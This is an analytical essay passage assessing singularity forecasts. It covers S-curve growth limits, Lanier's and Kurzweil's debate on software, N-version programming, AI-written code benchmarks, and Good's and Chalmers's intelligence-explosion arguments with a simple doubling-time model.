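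Five kinds of hardware mean four successful handovers. Laplace's rule of thumb for events we know only by their past record gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that something which has happened *n* times out of *n* will happen again. That is 5/6 for the next handover and 5/7 for two in a row, which is encouraging but far from a law. The estimate is also generous, because Kurzweil worked backwards from a technology that had succeeded, so he was certain to find an unbroken chain. Anyone drawing the same graph for travel in the 1960s would have found an unbroken chain from horses through trains and aeroplanes to rockets.

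Kurzweil also argued that technology does not run out of resources the way rabbits in a new habitat run out of food, because it draws on its own improving tools and on human ingenuity. He did not expect computing to come near its physical limits in the 21st century. Modis (2011), in *There will be no singularity extended*, accepted that one S-curve can pick up where another leaves off, but said that growth is slow between them. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, added that a chain of small S-curves traces a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

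### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

The usual formula for an S-curve, called the logistic, is

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ is the midpoint and *a* sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint this is almost the same as the exponential *M*e^(*a*(*t* − *t*₀)). Dividing one by the other gives a simple result: the S-curve lies below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling it is 1 percent lower, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent lower. Modis gives the same gap the other way round, with the exponential 11.1 percent above the S-curve.

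Kurzweil's graph of computing in the twentieth century covers about fourteen powers of ten, so a 10 percent gap between the data and an exponential curve would be invisible on it. Nobody can measure the price-performance of a 1940s computer that accurately anyway. An S-curve is 10 percent below the exponential it first followed when it reaches 10 percent of its ceiling. It is then only 3.2 of its original doubling times from its midpoint, where its percentage growth rate has halved. A technology that starts out doubling every 18 months can therefore still look exponential less than five years before it reaches that point.

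The same fact also makes it hard to argue that the ceiling is near. Modis tried to estimate the ceiling from what Kurzweil called the "knee" of an exponential, the stage where growth starts to look explosive. As Modis himself pointed out, an exponential has no knee, because rescaling the graph can move the apparent knee anywhere. He still picked plausible knees for American oil production, world population and Moore's law, and found them at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling, which would leave at most fourteenfold growth after the knee. His 2006 paper gave a range of 3 to 28 percent, from which he concluded that the most powerful supercomputer could never reach 10²⁵ operations a second. Kurzweil had forecast 10⁵⁰ and beyond.

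This argument is weak because it depends on a point that Modis says nobody can define, and because his ceiling for Moore's law was itself a forecast. Not all of his fitted ceilings have lasted. In 2005 he calculated that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would level off at 33 percent of the population. By 2012 he was certain that the number of users in Africa, China and India would eventually grow by a large factor.

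In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis returned to his milestones after twenty years. An exponential trend would have produced new ones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none, while his S-curve put the next at about 2033. He took this as confirmation of his view. But choosing milestones is a matter of judgment, as Modis himself had complained about Kurzweil's data, and someone who included gene editing or deep learning would get a different answer.

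### Allen and Greaves on complexity

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves challenged the assumption that discovery keeps pace with computing power in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, published in MIT Technology Review in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they reasoned that creating the software for human-level AI requires people to understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or build something equivalent from scratch. They did not expect success by 2045. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes their argument that the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Allen and Greaves called this the "complexity brake". If it is strong enough, better tools only make up for harder problems, and understanding does not accelerate.

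In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that the article cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his 2005 book. He had already answered a similar worry in his reply to Lanier, where he wrote that the human genome contains only about 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. He concluded that the brain's initial design cannot be extremely complicated and that most of its detail must come from growth and experience.

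The complexity brake may well be real in neuroscience, but it did not slow AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected, because engineers took their third option and built systems from scratch. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* describes the method as training a predictor on a very large body of data and then drawing out the abilities it has acquired. This did not require understanding the brain first, so the route Kurzweil thought most promising turned out to be unnecessary.

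### Chips since 2001

Moore's law had been slowing for a long time. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components would double every year, and by 1975 he had changed this to every two years. By April 2026, The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* described the law in the past tense, as something that had "held up for more than 50 years", so Kurzweil's date for its end was about right.

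He expected the growth rate of computing power per dollar to keep rising, but it has since fallen. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* implies that $1,000 should buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second in 2026, with the amount doubling every ten or eleven months. On Epoch AI's figures, the real amount is nearly a thousand times less and doubles every 1.7 years.

Ordinary exponential growth has held up much better. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a summary of a later Epoch AI study, the cost of computing fell by a factor of 1.51 a year between 1940 and 2001, halving every 1.7 years. That is the same as the recent rate for AI chips, though the exact match is partly luck because the two series measure different machines. Still, the price of computing kept falling as Moore's law slowed, as Kurzweil said it would. It fell at about its old average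 rate, without the acceleration he needed for his dates.

### The falling cost of AI

The fastest exponential trend in the field is now the fall in the cost of AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. On one exam of PhD-level science questions, a score of 75 percent cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

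The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when a model first reaches it, at 66 percent a quarter, and the decline slows to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Newer models then reach higher scores, and the prices of those scores fall steeply too. This looks much like Kurzweil's succession of S-curves. But the series has only three years of detailed data, companies may train their models specifically for the tests, and a lower price for an old ability is not the same as a new ability.

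As in *The Price of Progress*, cheaper chips explain only a small part of this fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability about sixfold a year. Other estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an older figure of threefold a year and argues for 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

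Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that algorithms have contributed most. He is the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he reported that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than ten times the *GATE* estimate for GPT-4, a far weaker model.

This supports Kurzweil's general claim that innovation keeps a trend going when one source of growth weakens, but not the method he and Moravec used to predict dates for machine intelligence from a graph of hardware prices. In 2001 Kurzweil thought that software development productivity doubled only every six years, far more slowly than hardware improved.

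AI companies first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), then improve it by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Recently, reinforcement learning replaced pretraining as the source of progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and its successors o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, with error measures of about 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, but they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of overall capability. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3, as the blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

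Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, about when reasoning models appeared. Modis would have predicted a lull during such a handover, so this is one clear case in Kurzweil's favor, though it covers only a couple of years.

### What the new curves measure

Whether AI progress looks linear or exponential still depends partly on the units used to measure it. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 38 tests into a single scale of capability, on which the best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. They then converted the scale into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In those units, the same progress is exponential, with task length doubling about every five months.

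In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam argued in November 2026 that task length is also misleading, although it sounds more relevant to the real world. The tests favour neat tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. Naam found that data from inside OpenAI and Google show models managing much shorter tasks in messy real work, and that at OpenAI the length grew more slowly between June and October than the published forecasts implied. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch AI, also in November, tried six models on its own staff's work and none met the standard it expects of an employee. These results support Lanier's argument. As with Time's forecast, the measured trend has continued, but the expected consequence has come more slowly.

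Money is one limit on this growth that is already visible. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, close to $40 billion a year, and that this spending is growing fourfold annually. Kurzweil's equations include growing expenditure of this kind and set no limit on it. Three more years at the same rate would bring one company's spending to about $2.6 trillion a year. Spending will therefore have to grow more slowly before long, and cheaper chips and better algorithms will have to supply more of the growth.

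## Whether faster computers bring better software

Cheap chips and growing budgets support the prediction only if people can use them to write programs that think, and Lanier doubted this more than any other step. He called it the "Great Shame of computer science" that people could not write much better software as computers got much faster. One of his examples was Unix, an operating system, which is the basic program that a computer's other programs depend on. He had hated Unix in the 1970s, and in 2000 investors were excited about Linux, which he considered the same thing under a new name.

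He even suspected a "reverse Moore's Law", in which software gets slower and more bloated as processors get faster, until it uses up all the available computing power. He admitted this was not entirely fair, because speech recognition, translation and large databases had improved. But he thought the core techniques of programming had fallen far behind the hardware.

### Why an hour's job took all night

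Lanier told a story to explain the problem to non-programmers. Around 1990 he owned a laptop with a program that indexed his files so he could search them by content. Indexing took about an hour. Ten years later his laptop was better in every way, but he had to leave the indexing program running overnight.

If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about a hundred times faster in ten years. If "overnight" means eight hours, the job had grown about 800-fold, measured by processor speed. Lanier blamed several things for this growth, starting with the mathematics of algorithms, the step-by-step procedures that programs follow.

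The time an algorithm takes depends on the number of items it handles, *n*. Finding the largest number in a list takes time proportional to *n*, since the computer looks at each number once. Good methods of sorting a list take time proportional to *n* log *n*. Comparing every item with every other takes time proportional to *n*². The table shows what happens to a job that at first has a million items and takes an hour, if the amount of data and the speed of the computer both double every 18 months.

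| Time is proportional to | At the start | After 10 years | After 15 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| *n* log *n* | 1 hour | 1 hour 20 minutes | 1 hour 30 minutes | 2 hours |
| *n*² | 1 hour | 4 days | 43 days | 120 years |

Lanier was right that few essential algorithms are as good as those in the first row. But he also wrote that doubling the size of a problem usually makes it take a lot more than twice as long, which is an exaggeration for sorting. Sorting two million items takes about 2.1 times as long as sorting one million.

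Building an index mostly means reading files and sorting their words, so it belongs near the second row. If Lanier's files had grown as fast as his processor, the algorithm would account for about 20 minutes of the extra seven hours. The next cause he gave probably accounts for more. The capacity of hard disks had grown faster than the speed at which computers could read them. If he had a hundred times as much data and could read it only twelve times as fast, the job would take about eight hours however fast the processor was. Lanier compared this to gridlock on a badly designed road. The same kind of bottleneck now holds back brain simulations.

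Kurzweil answered that people wait for their computers because they keep giving them more to do. He argued that faster machines would soon remove the delays if people stopped expanding what their software does, and he invited Lanier to try doing a day's work on a fifteen-year-old computer. His argument is a fair reply to the indexing story. The new laptop could have indexed the original files in well under an hour, so the program's slowness shows that it had far more to do, not that the software was worse.

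The running time of some problems grows too fast for better hardware to help much. If every added item doubles the running time, a computer a million times faster can handle only 20 more items in the same time. Nobody in 2000 knew whether intelligence was a problem of this kind. Kurzweil pointed out that the connections between neurons work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet the brain works in real time. Efficient methods for intelligence must therefore exist, although they may be hard to find.

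### Old code and brittleness

The rest of Lanier's case was about how people write programs. As a program grows, old code makes up more of it, and pieces written in different settings turn out to be slightly incompatible. Making code easy for the next programmer to work with takes time and money, so each programmer takes shortcuts that leave the next one worse off. Faster processors add to the pressure, because companies hurry to release new versions that take advantage of them. Lanier thought that such failings "might arise even if non-human agents were writing the code".

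He thought the main cause was brittleness. Software "breaks before it bends", meaning it tends to fail outright when something small is wrong. One wrong character can stop a program from running, whereas a bridge with one loose bolt usually stays up. Programmers are therefore afraid to touch old code that works, and everyone who builds on it gets locked in to decisions made years earlier.

Six years later, Lanier still held that software does not improve the way hardware does. In Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006), he described two founders of computer science departments who had just lost half an hour trying to read their email. He had also received somebody else's personal email because of a bug on a server belonging to a famous technologist who had publicly disputed his view.

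Lanier's last argument was against the hope that software would fix itself. Some of his colleagues imagined running a neural network on top of Linux. A neural network is a program of many simple connected units that adjusts its connections through training. Moore's law would make the network so large and fast that it would have a moment of insight and rewrite its own operating system. Lanier replied that, in every example we know, a layer that can change fast cannot change much. Germs quickly adapt to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Programmers could quickly write a new Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like all the other applets.

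This is the weakest part of the argument. Lanier said only that the trade-off "might be" inherent, and one of his own examples counts against it. He described nurture and nature in the human mind as fast and slow layers, but people's ideas have advanced from stone tools to computers while their genes have hardly changed.

He saw no evidence that Moore's law would improve hardware fast enough to overcome all these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements". He thought good software might be possible, but did not expect faster hardware alone to produce it.

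### Kurzweil's defence of software

Kurzweil thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", being too absorbed in current difficulties to see the larger trend. He recalled the biochemists of 1985 who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the human genome and doubted that anyone could transcribe all of it in 15 years. But those biochemists already had a method that worked and only needed a faster one, while in 2000 nobody had a method for writing an intelligent program.

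He based his six-year doubling time for software productivity on his own companies, where teams of three or four people were doing in a few months work that, 25 years earlier, had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. Labour fell very roughly from 144 person-months to 10, which fits a doubling time of six or seven years. Even so, the estimate supports much of Lanier's point, because over 30 years programmers would become about 32 times as productive, while hardware that doubled every year would improve about a billion times.

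Speech recognition supported Kurzweil's case better. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not follow continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could follow continuous speech. The number of words per dollar had risen 10,000-fold in 16 years, about as fast as hardware had improved. Words per dollar is a crude measure of quality, but it grew much faster than the six-year doubling Kurzweil estimated for programming in general. Moravec also cited speech recognition as a case of programs that learn from examples.

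Kurzweil denied that complex software has to be brittle. He cited programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in intensive care, and said he knew of no crash that automatic landing software had caused. Such a record is evidence of reliability, but Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical testing cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. If the target is one failure in a billion hours, for example, a single copy of the program would have to run for more than 100,000 years to reach a billion hours. Kurzweil's examples are also compatible with Lanier's position, because Lanier had said that people could approximate reliable software at great expense.

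Kurzweil's main answer was that Lanier had ignored his plan for getting the software of intelligence, which was to copy the brain's methods. He cited Lloyd Watts, who had built computer models of more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. A speech recognition system that used these models as its first stage could pick out one speaker against background noise, which earlier systems could not do. Kurzweil expected detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and he considered that estimate conservative.

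Kurzweil also argued that the software would not have to be as brittle as Lanier feared, because it would not consist of explicit rules. In his own field, pattern recognition, engineers used self-organizing methods, such as neural networks, which could produce complex behaviour that their designers had not predicted. He saw these methods as a way to make a system more complex without making it more fragile, though not as an easy short cut to intelligence.

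### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

In his reply to Lanier, the historian of technology George Dyson instead praised bad code. McCarty (2000) quoted most of the reply in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, a message to a mailing list for humanities scholars. Dyson recalled that early programmers could fix their code but could not trust their machines from one moment to the next, and that von Neumann had worked out how to get reliable results from unreliable parts. Dyson thought it made no difference whether the hardware or the code was the "lousy" part.

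Von Neumann had explained the method in lectures at the California Institute of Technology. As von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, described it, the same information goes into several identical machines, and the designer accepts whatever answer most of them give. With three machines that each have a probability *p* of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two fail together. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

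3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If each machine is wrong once in 100 times, the majority is wrong only about three times in 10,000.

Von Neumann's calculation allowed for failures in the parts that count the votes. When each voting part fails 8 percent of the time, repeated voting settles at an error rate of about 10 percent. When each fails a sixth of the time or more, voting cannot help, and after enough steps the output is no better than a coin toss. In his first complete design, each extra step in a chain of operations also roughly tripled the number of parts. He called this impractical and went on to a scheme that sent each message along a bundle of many wires.

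Von Neumann's method is harder to apply to software than Dyson suggested. Valves in different machines wear out independently, but a mistake in a program is in every copy of it. Three copies of a faulty program will all give the same wrong answer, so a majority vote among them will not correct it. Engineers need different programs that do the same job but fail on different occasions.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had students at two American universities write 27 programs from the same specification without discussing the work. Each program had to read simulated radar signals and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more.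 The researchers checked every result against the output of another program that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99 percent of the tests. But they failed together far more often than independent programs would, and on some tests eight were wrong at once. If every program had failed independently on 1 percent of the tests, a higher rate than any of them had, eight would have failed on the same test in only about one of every 5,000 repetitions of the whole experiment. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately tend to make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

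Voting can still help, but much less than the formula predicts. The question is practical again because AI has made programs cheap to write. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to write many versions of the same program, which used to cost too much outside safety-critical work. If one model writes all the versions, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

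Dyson's second idea has held up better. He thought bad code would push programmers towards systems that tolerate errors, as living cells do when molecules find each other by matching patterns instead of exact addresses. According to the writer Andrew Smith, Dyson argues in his later book *Analogia* that early programmers needed rigid techniques to make up for unreliable hardware. Now that hardware is almost free of errors, software can be looser and work with probabilities, as it does in machine learning.

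### Programs that nobody wrote

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and their abilities come mostly from training. Engineers write a program that sets up the network and trains it, but they don't choose the values of its billions of parameters. Each time the network predicts a word during training, the program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After training on trillions of words, the network can answer questions and write programs.

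This weakens the claim that people must write intelligent software by hand. Lanier had written that "someone is going to have to write the software that gets the process going", and that humans had shown no sign of being able to do so. People did write a learning procedure that got the process going, and it turned out to be much easier to write than a mind. Most of the troubles he listed get worse as people write more code, but engineers can make a network a hundred times larger without writing nearly a hundred times as much code. They can also use extra computing power for a larger network or more training. Faster computers therefore did bring better software, through the kind of program that Lanier had pictured running ineffectively on top of Linux.

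He can still argue that hardware was not enough. The learning methods needed years of research, and better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than cheaper chips. These advances may be the "unforeseen intellectual achievements" he asked for, although Kurzweil had foreseen some of them. Kurzweil was right that learning would remove the need for explicit rules, but the design did not come from the brain as he expected.

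Learned systems are also less brittle in Lanier's sense. A language model usually understands a question with a spelling mistake in it, whereas one wrong character in a command would make most of the software he criticized fail. But learned systems have similar failures. A model can solve a hard problem and then get an easier one wrong, and a small change in wording can change its answer. Engineers have no faulty line of code to find. They can train the model further, but they cannot be sure that this has fixed the error or has not caused another. This uncertainty matters most for security, because an attacker needs only one input that makes the system misbehave.

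### Code written by AI

Neural networks now write ordinary programs too, and those programs can break as easily as any others. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) reports that, according to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The prospectus does not define a contribution or give the share of this code that goes into use without human changes. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, gives lower figures from other companies: 75 percent for Google, up from 25 percent in October 2024, and 20 to 30 percent for some of Microsoft's code. He warns that the companies do not all count the same thing.

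The amount of code has risen even faster than AI's share of it. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* put the figure at eight times for the second quarter and added that the real gain in productivity was unclear. Either output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, or the two figures count different things. The volume of code is a poor answer to Lanier's complaint that programs were bloated, because a company that measures its progress by volume will count bloat as an improvement.

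A better test is whether the people responsible for a program would accept the code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built to test this in *Introducing FrontierCode*. They argue that models have already shown they can write correct code, and that the question now is whether they can write good code. In a later version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a model must fix a problem in a real open-source project without help. The graders then run tests that the model has not seen and apply a checklist that one of the project's maintainers wrote. The checklist covers whether the change works, whether it breaks anything else, and whether it is clean and follows the project's conventions.

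Code that works often fails this test. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, scored 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real programming tasks from public projects, but only 29.3 percent on FrontierCode. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their grading, so not all of the gap is due to poor quality. Scores are rising quickly. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.1 scored 32.4 percent on FrontierCode 2.0 and its successor Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8 percent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1 percent.

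In late 2026, the best of these models produced a change worth keeping about half the time on hard problems. This gives some support to Lanier's guess that non-human programmers would also leave messy code for their successors. It does not settle his larger question of whether software is unwieldy by nature or because of human error, since the models learned to program from code people had written.

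AI has done more to reduce lock-in to old code. In Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the payments company Stripe reports that Fable 5 carried out a migration across 50 million lines of its code in a day, which would have taken a whole team more than two months by hand. Lock-in depends on how much work it takes to change existing software, and if results like this are typical, that amount is falling fast.

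An Anthropic engineer has also tried something close to Lanier's story about the neural network and the operating system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. For eight days, the model directed more than 1,000 subagents, AI workers that each take on part of a job. The result starts up on a laptop and has its own core, windows, a login screen, and drivers for the disk, keyboard and network. Lanier thought such a layer could make only small changes, but this is a large one. Still, replacing Linux would also mean making decades of existing programs and devices work with the new system, which is the kind of work he thought was hardest.

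Faults in old code also last a long time. In October 2026, security researchers used AI models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. They found critical flaws, and PHP's developers rushed to release fixes. People had been maintaining PHP for decades, so this was the kind of brittleness Lanier described. AI made the flaws easier to find, which helps whoever looks first, possibly an attacker.

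People still decide what most of this software should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which people programmed with Claude between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. People from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did. Knowledge of the subject made more difference than occupation. When people knew more about the subject, Claude did more work for each instruction and the session succeeded more often.

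## Machines that design better machines

The models that write most of Anthropic's code also help to build the next models. If each model makes its successor both better and quicker to build, machine ability could far exceed what people would achieve by themselves. The prediction needs something like this, because otherwise machines might reach the human level and then keep improving only as fast as before.

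### Good's argument and Vinge's addition

Good made the argument in a few sentences in 1965. Its steps are:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every person in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

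Step 1 is a definition, so it can't be false, but it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. Step 2 is hard to dispute, although making a better machine also takes factories and experiments.

Step 3 is less secure than it looks. Good compared the machine with "any man however clever", but thousands of people design a modern computer, using tools and knowledge from earlier generations. A machine could be cleverer than each of these people and still design worse computers than they do together. A believer can answer that whoever owns one such machine can soon run thousands of copies.

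Step 4 has the largest gap. We can't infer from a machine's ability to design a better one how much better the new machine will be or how soon it will arrive. If the improvements shrink, or each takes longer than the last, there may be no explosion, so Good claimed too much when he wrote "unquestionably".

Vinge quoted Good and added that progress driven by greater intelligence would include making still more intelligent beings "on a still-shorter time scale". In his analogy with evolution, animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. Machines that ran such trials even faster, he argued, would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals.

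This is evidence that the pace of invention can jump, but one past jump can't show that later jumps come closer together. Vinge also doubted that speed alone would be enough. He asked whether a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight.

He also explained that hardware might stall before any runaway began if chips became too complicated for engineers to automate enough of the design work. People would then have very powerful computers, but nothing would ever "wake up".

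### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, rebuilt the argument so that critics could see what they had to deny. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

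1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise allows for "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The dates are deliberately loose. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades, so someone could accept the whole argument and still reject every date in the forecasts made in 2000. Chalmers said he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, because he agreed with Lanier that software was the main difficulty.

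For the first premise, he pointed out that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people ought to be able to do it faster by design. The second premise depends on how people make the first AI, because some methods can't easily be extended to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Similarly, beyond a certain point, a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning can be extended, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. They have been doing both for years, so the second premise now looks strong.

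The argument depends most on its third premise, which requires what Chalmers called a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious threat to this thesis. For example, the first generation of machines might be 10 percent more intelligent than its makers, the second 5 percent more intelligent than the first, the third 2.5 percent more intelligent than the second, and so on. Each generation would surpass the last, but intelligence would never rise more than about 21 percent above where it started.

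Chalmers still found the thesis plausible. He thought the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. This is weak evidence, because Turing built on the work of other mathematicians, and many people about as clever as he was designed nothing comparable. The example shows that a small difference in ability can matter a lot, but not that each gain will lead to another of the same size.

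He also showed that the argument doesn't need a single quantity called intelligence. It needs only an ability that helps create more of itself, such as programming, and some link between that ability and the ones people care about, such as doing science. The loop could even start below human level. This version fits the present better than Good's, because AI companies are using models that program well but are worse than people at many other things to make better models.

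### How long each round takes

The simplest model of a runaway concerns speed. Chalmers traces it to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an artificial intelligence researcher, and quotes a short version that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. Suppose that designers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The total is

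2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... = 4 years

and in that time speed would double infinitely often. Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete. In subsequent work, Yudkowsky treated the explosion as a question about "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a mind gains by spending its abilities on improving itself.

A slightly more general model makes that question precise. Let the first doubling of ability take one year, and let each later doubling take *f* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take

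1 + *f* + *f*² + ... + *f*^(*n*−1) = (1 − *f*^*n*)/(1 − *f*) years

for any *f* other than 1. If *f* is less than 1, the total never passes 1/(1 − *f*) years, however many doublings there are.

The value of *f* depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose machines do all the research, and machines with twice the ability do twice as much of it in a year. If each doubling of ability takes *w* times as much research as the last, then *f* = *w*/2.

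| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last (*w*) | *f* | Time for ten doublings | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 0.5 | 2 years | unlimited doublings within 2 years |
| 1.6 times | 0.8 | 4.5 years | unlimited doublings within 5 years |
| 2 times | 1 | 10 years | exponential growth |
| 2.5 times | 1.25 | 33 years | growth keeps slowing |

Ten doublings make a machine about a thousand times as able. Research can keep getting harder and still produce an explosion in ability, as long as each doubling of ability makes further research less than twice as hard.

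Nothing real can double infinitely often. With *f* = 0.5, the 21st doubling would leave only 30 seconds to design, train and test a new system. Energy is finite, and physics limits how fast any computer can run. Chalmers accepted this but saw little reason to think that human brains are near those limits. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he defined an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to far above the human level. On that definition, *f* only has to stay below 1 for long enough to reach that level, and growth can level off afterwards.

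### Whether ideas get harder to find too fast

The best-known evidence on *w* comes from economics. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The philosopher David Thorstad used this result in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) to argue that a self-improving machine would also need more and more work for each gain.

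Chips, however, are a poor example for his argument. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over roughly twenty doublings, so each doubling needed only about 15 percent more research than the last. In the model above, that makes *w* about 1.15 and *f* about 0.58, well inside the range for an explosion. The researchers were people, who did not become twice as productive every time the chips improved, so chip progress did not explode.

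Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy support Thorstad much better. The yield of research halved about every 13 years, while productivity takes several decades to double. Each doubling of productivity therefore needs several times as much research as the last, so *f* is well above 1.

Thorstad also questioned whether a better machine is a proportionately better researcher. In chess and some other fields, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability grows the same way, a machine with twice the computing power may do much less than twice as much research, and the model above is too optimistic. But a linear gain on one scale can be an exponential gain on another, as with the measures of AI progress, so we can't infer from chess ratings how much research a better machine would do.

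Some estimates now exist for AI research itself. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought considered whether software improvements alone could cause runaway progress. They assumed that the amount of hardware stays fixed and asked how many times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles, a number they called *r*. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates once AI research is fully automated.

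In a second Forethought paper that year, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave *r* a middle estimate of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Since *w* = 2^(1/*r*), the middle estimate gives *w* = 1.78 and *f* = 0.89. If the first doubling took a year, unlimited doublings would take about nine years in total. Algorithms already improve several-fold a year, so the first doubling would probably take much less than a year. But at the bottom of the range, *f* is about 2.8, and progress soon becomes very slow.

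Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. These estimates rest on judgment as much as measurement, because no one has yet observed fully automated AI research.

### Computing power and experiments

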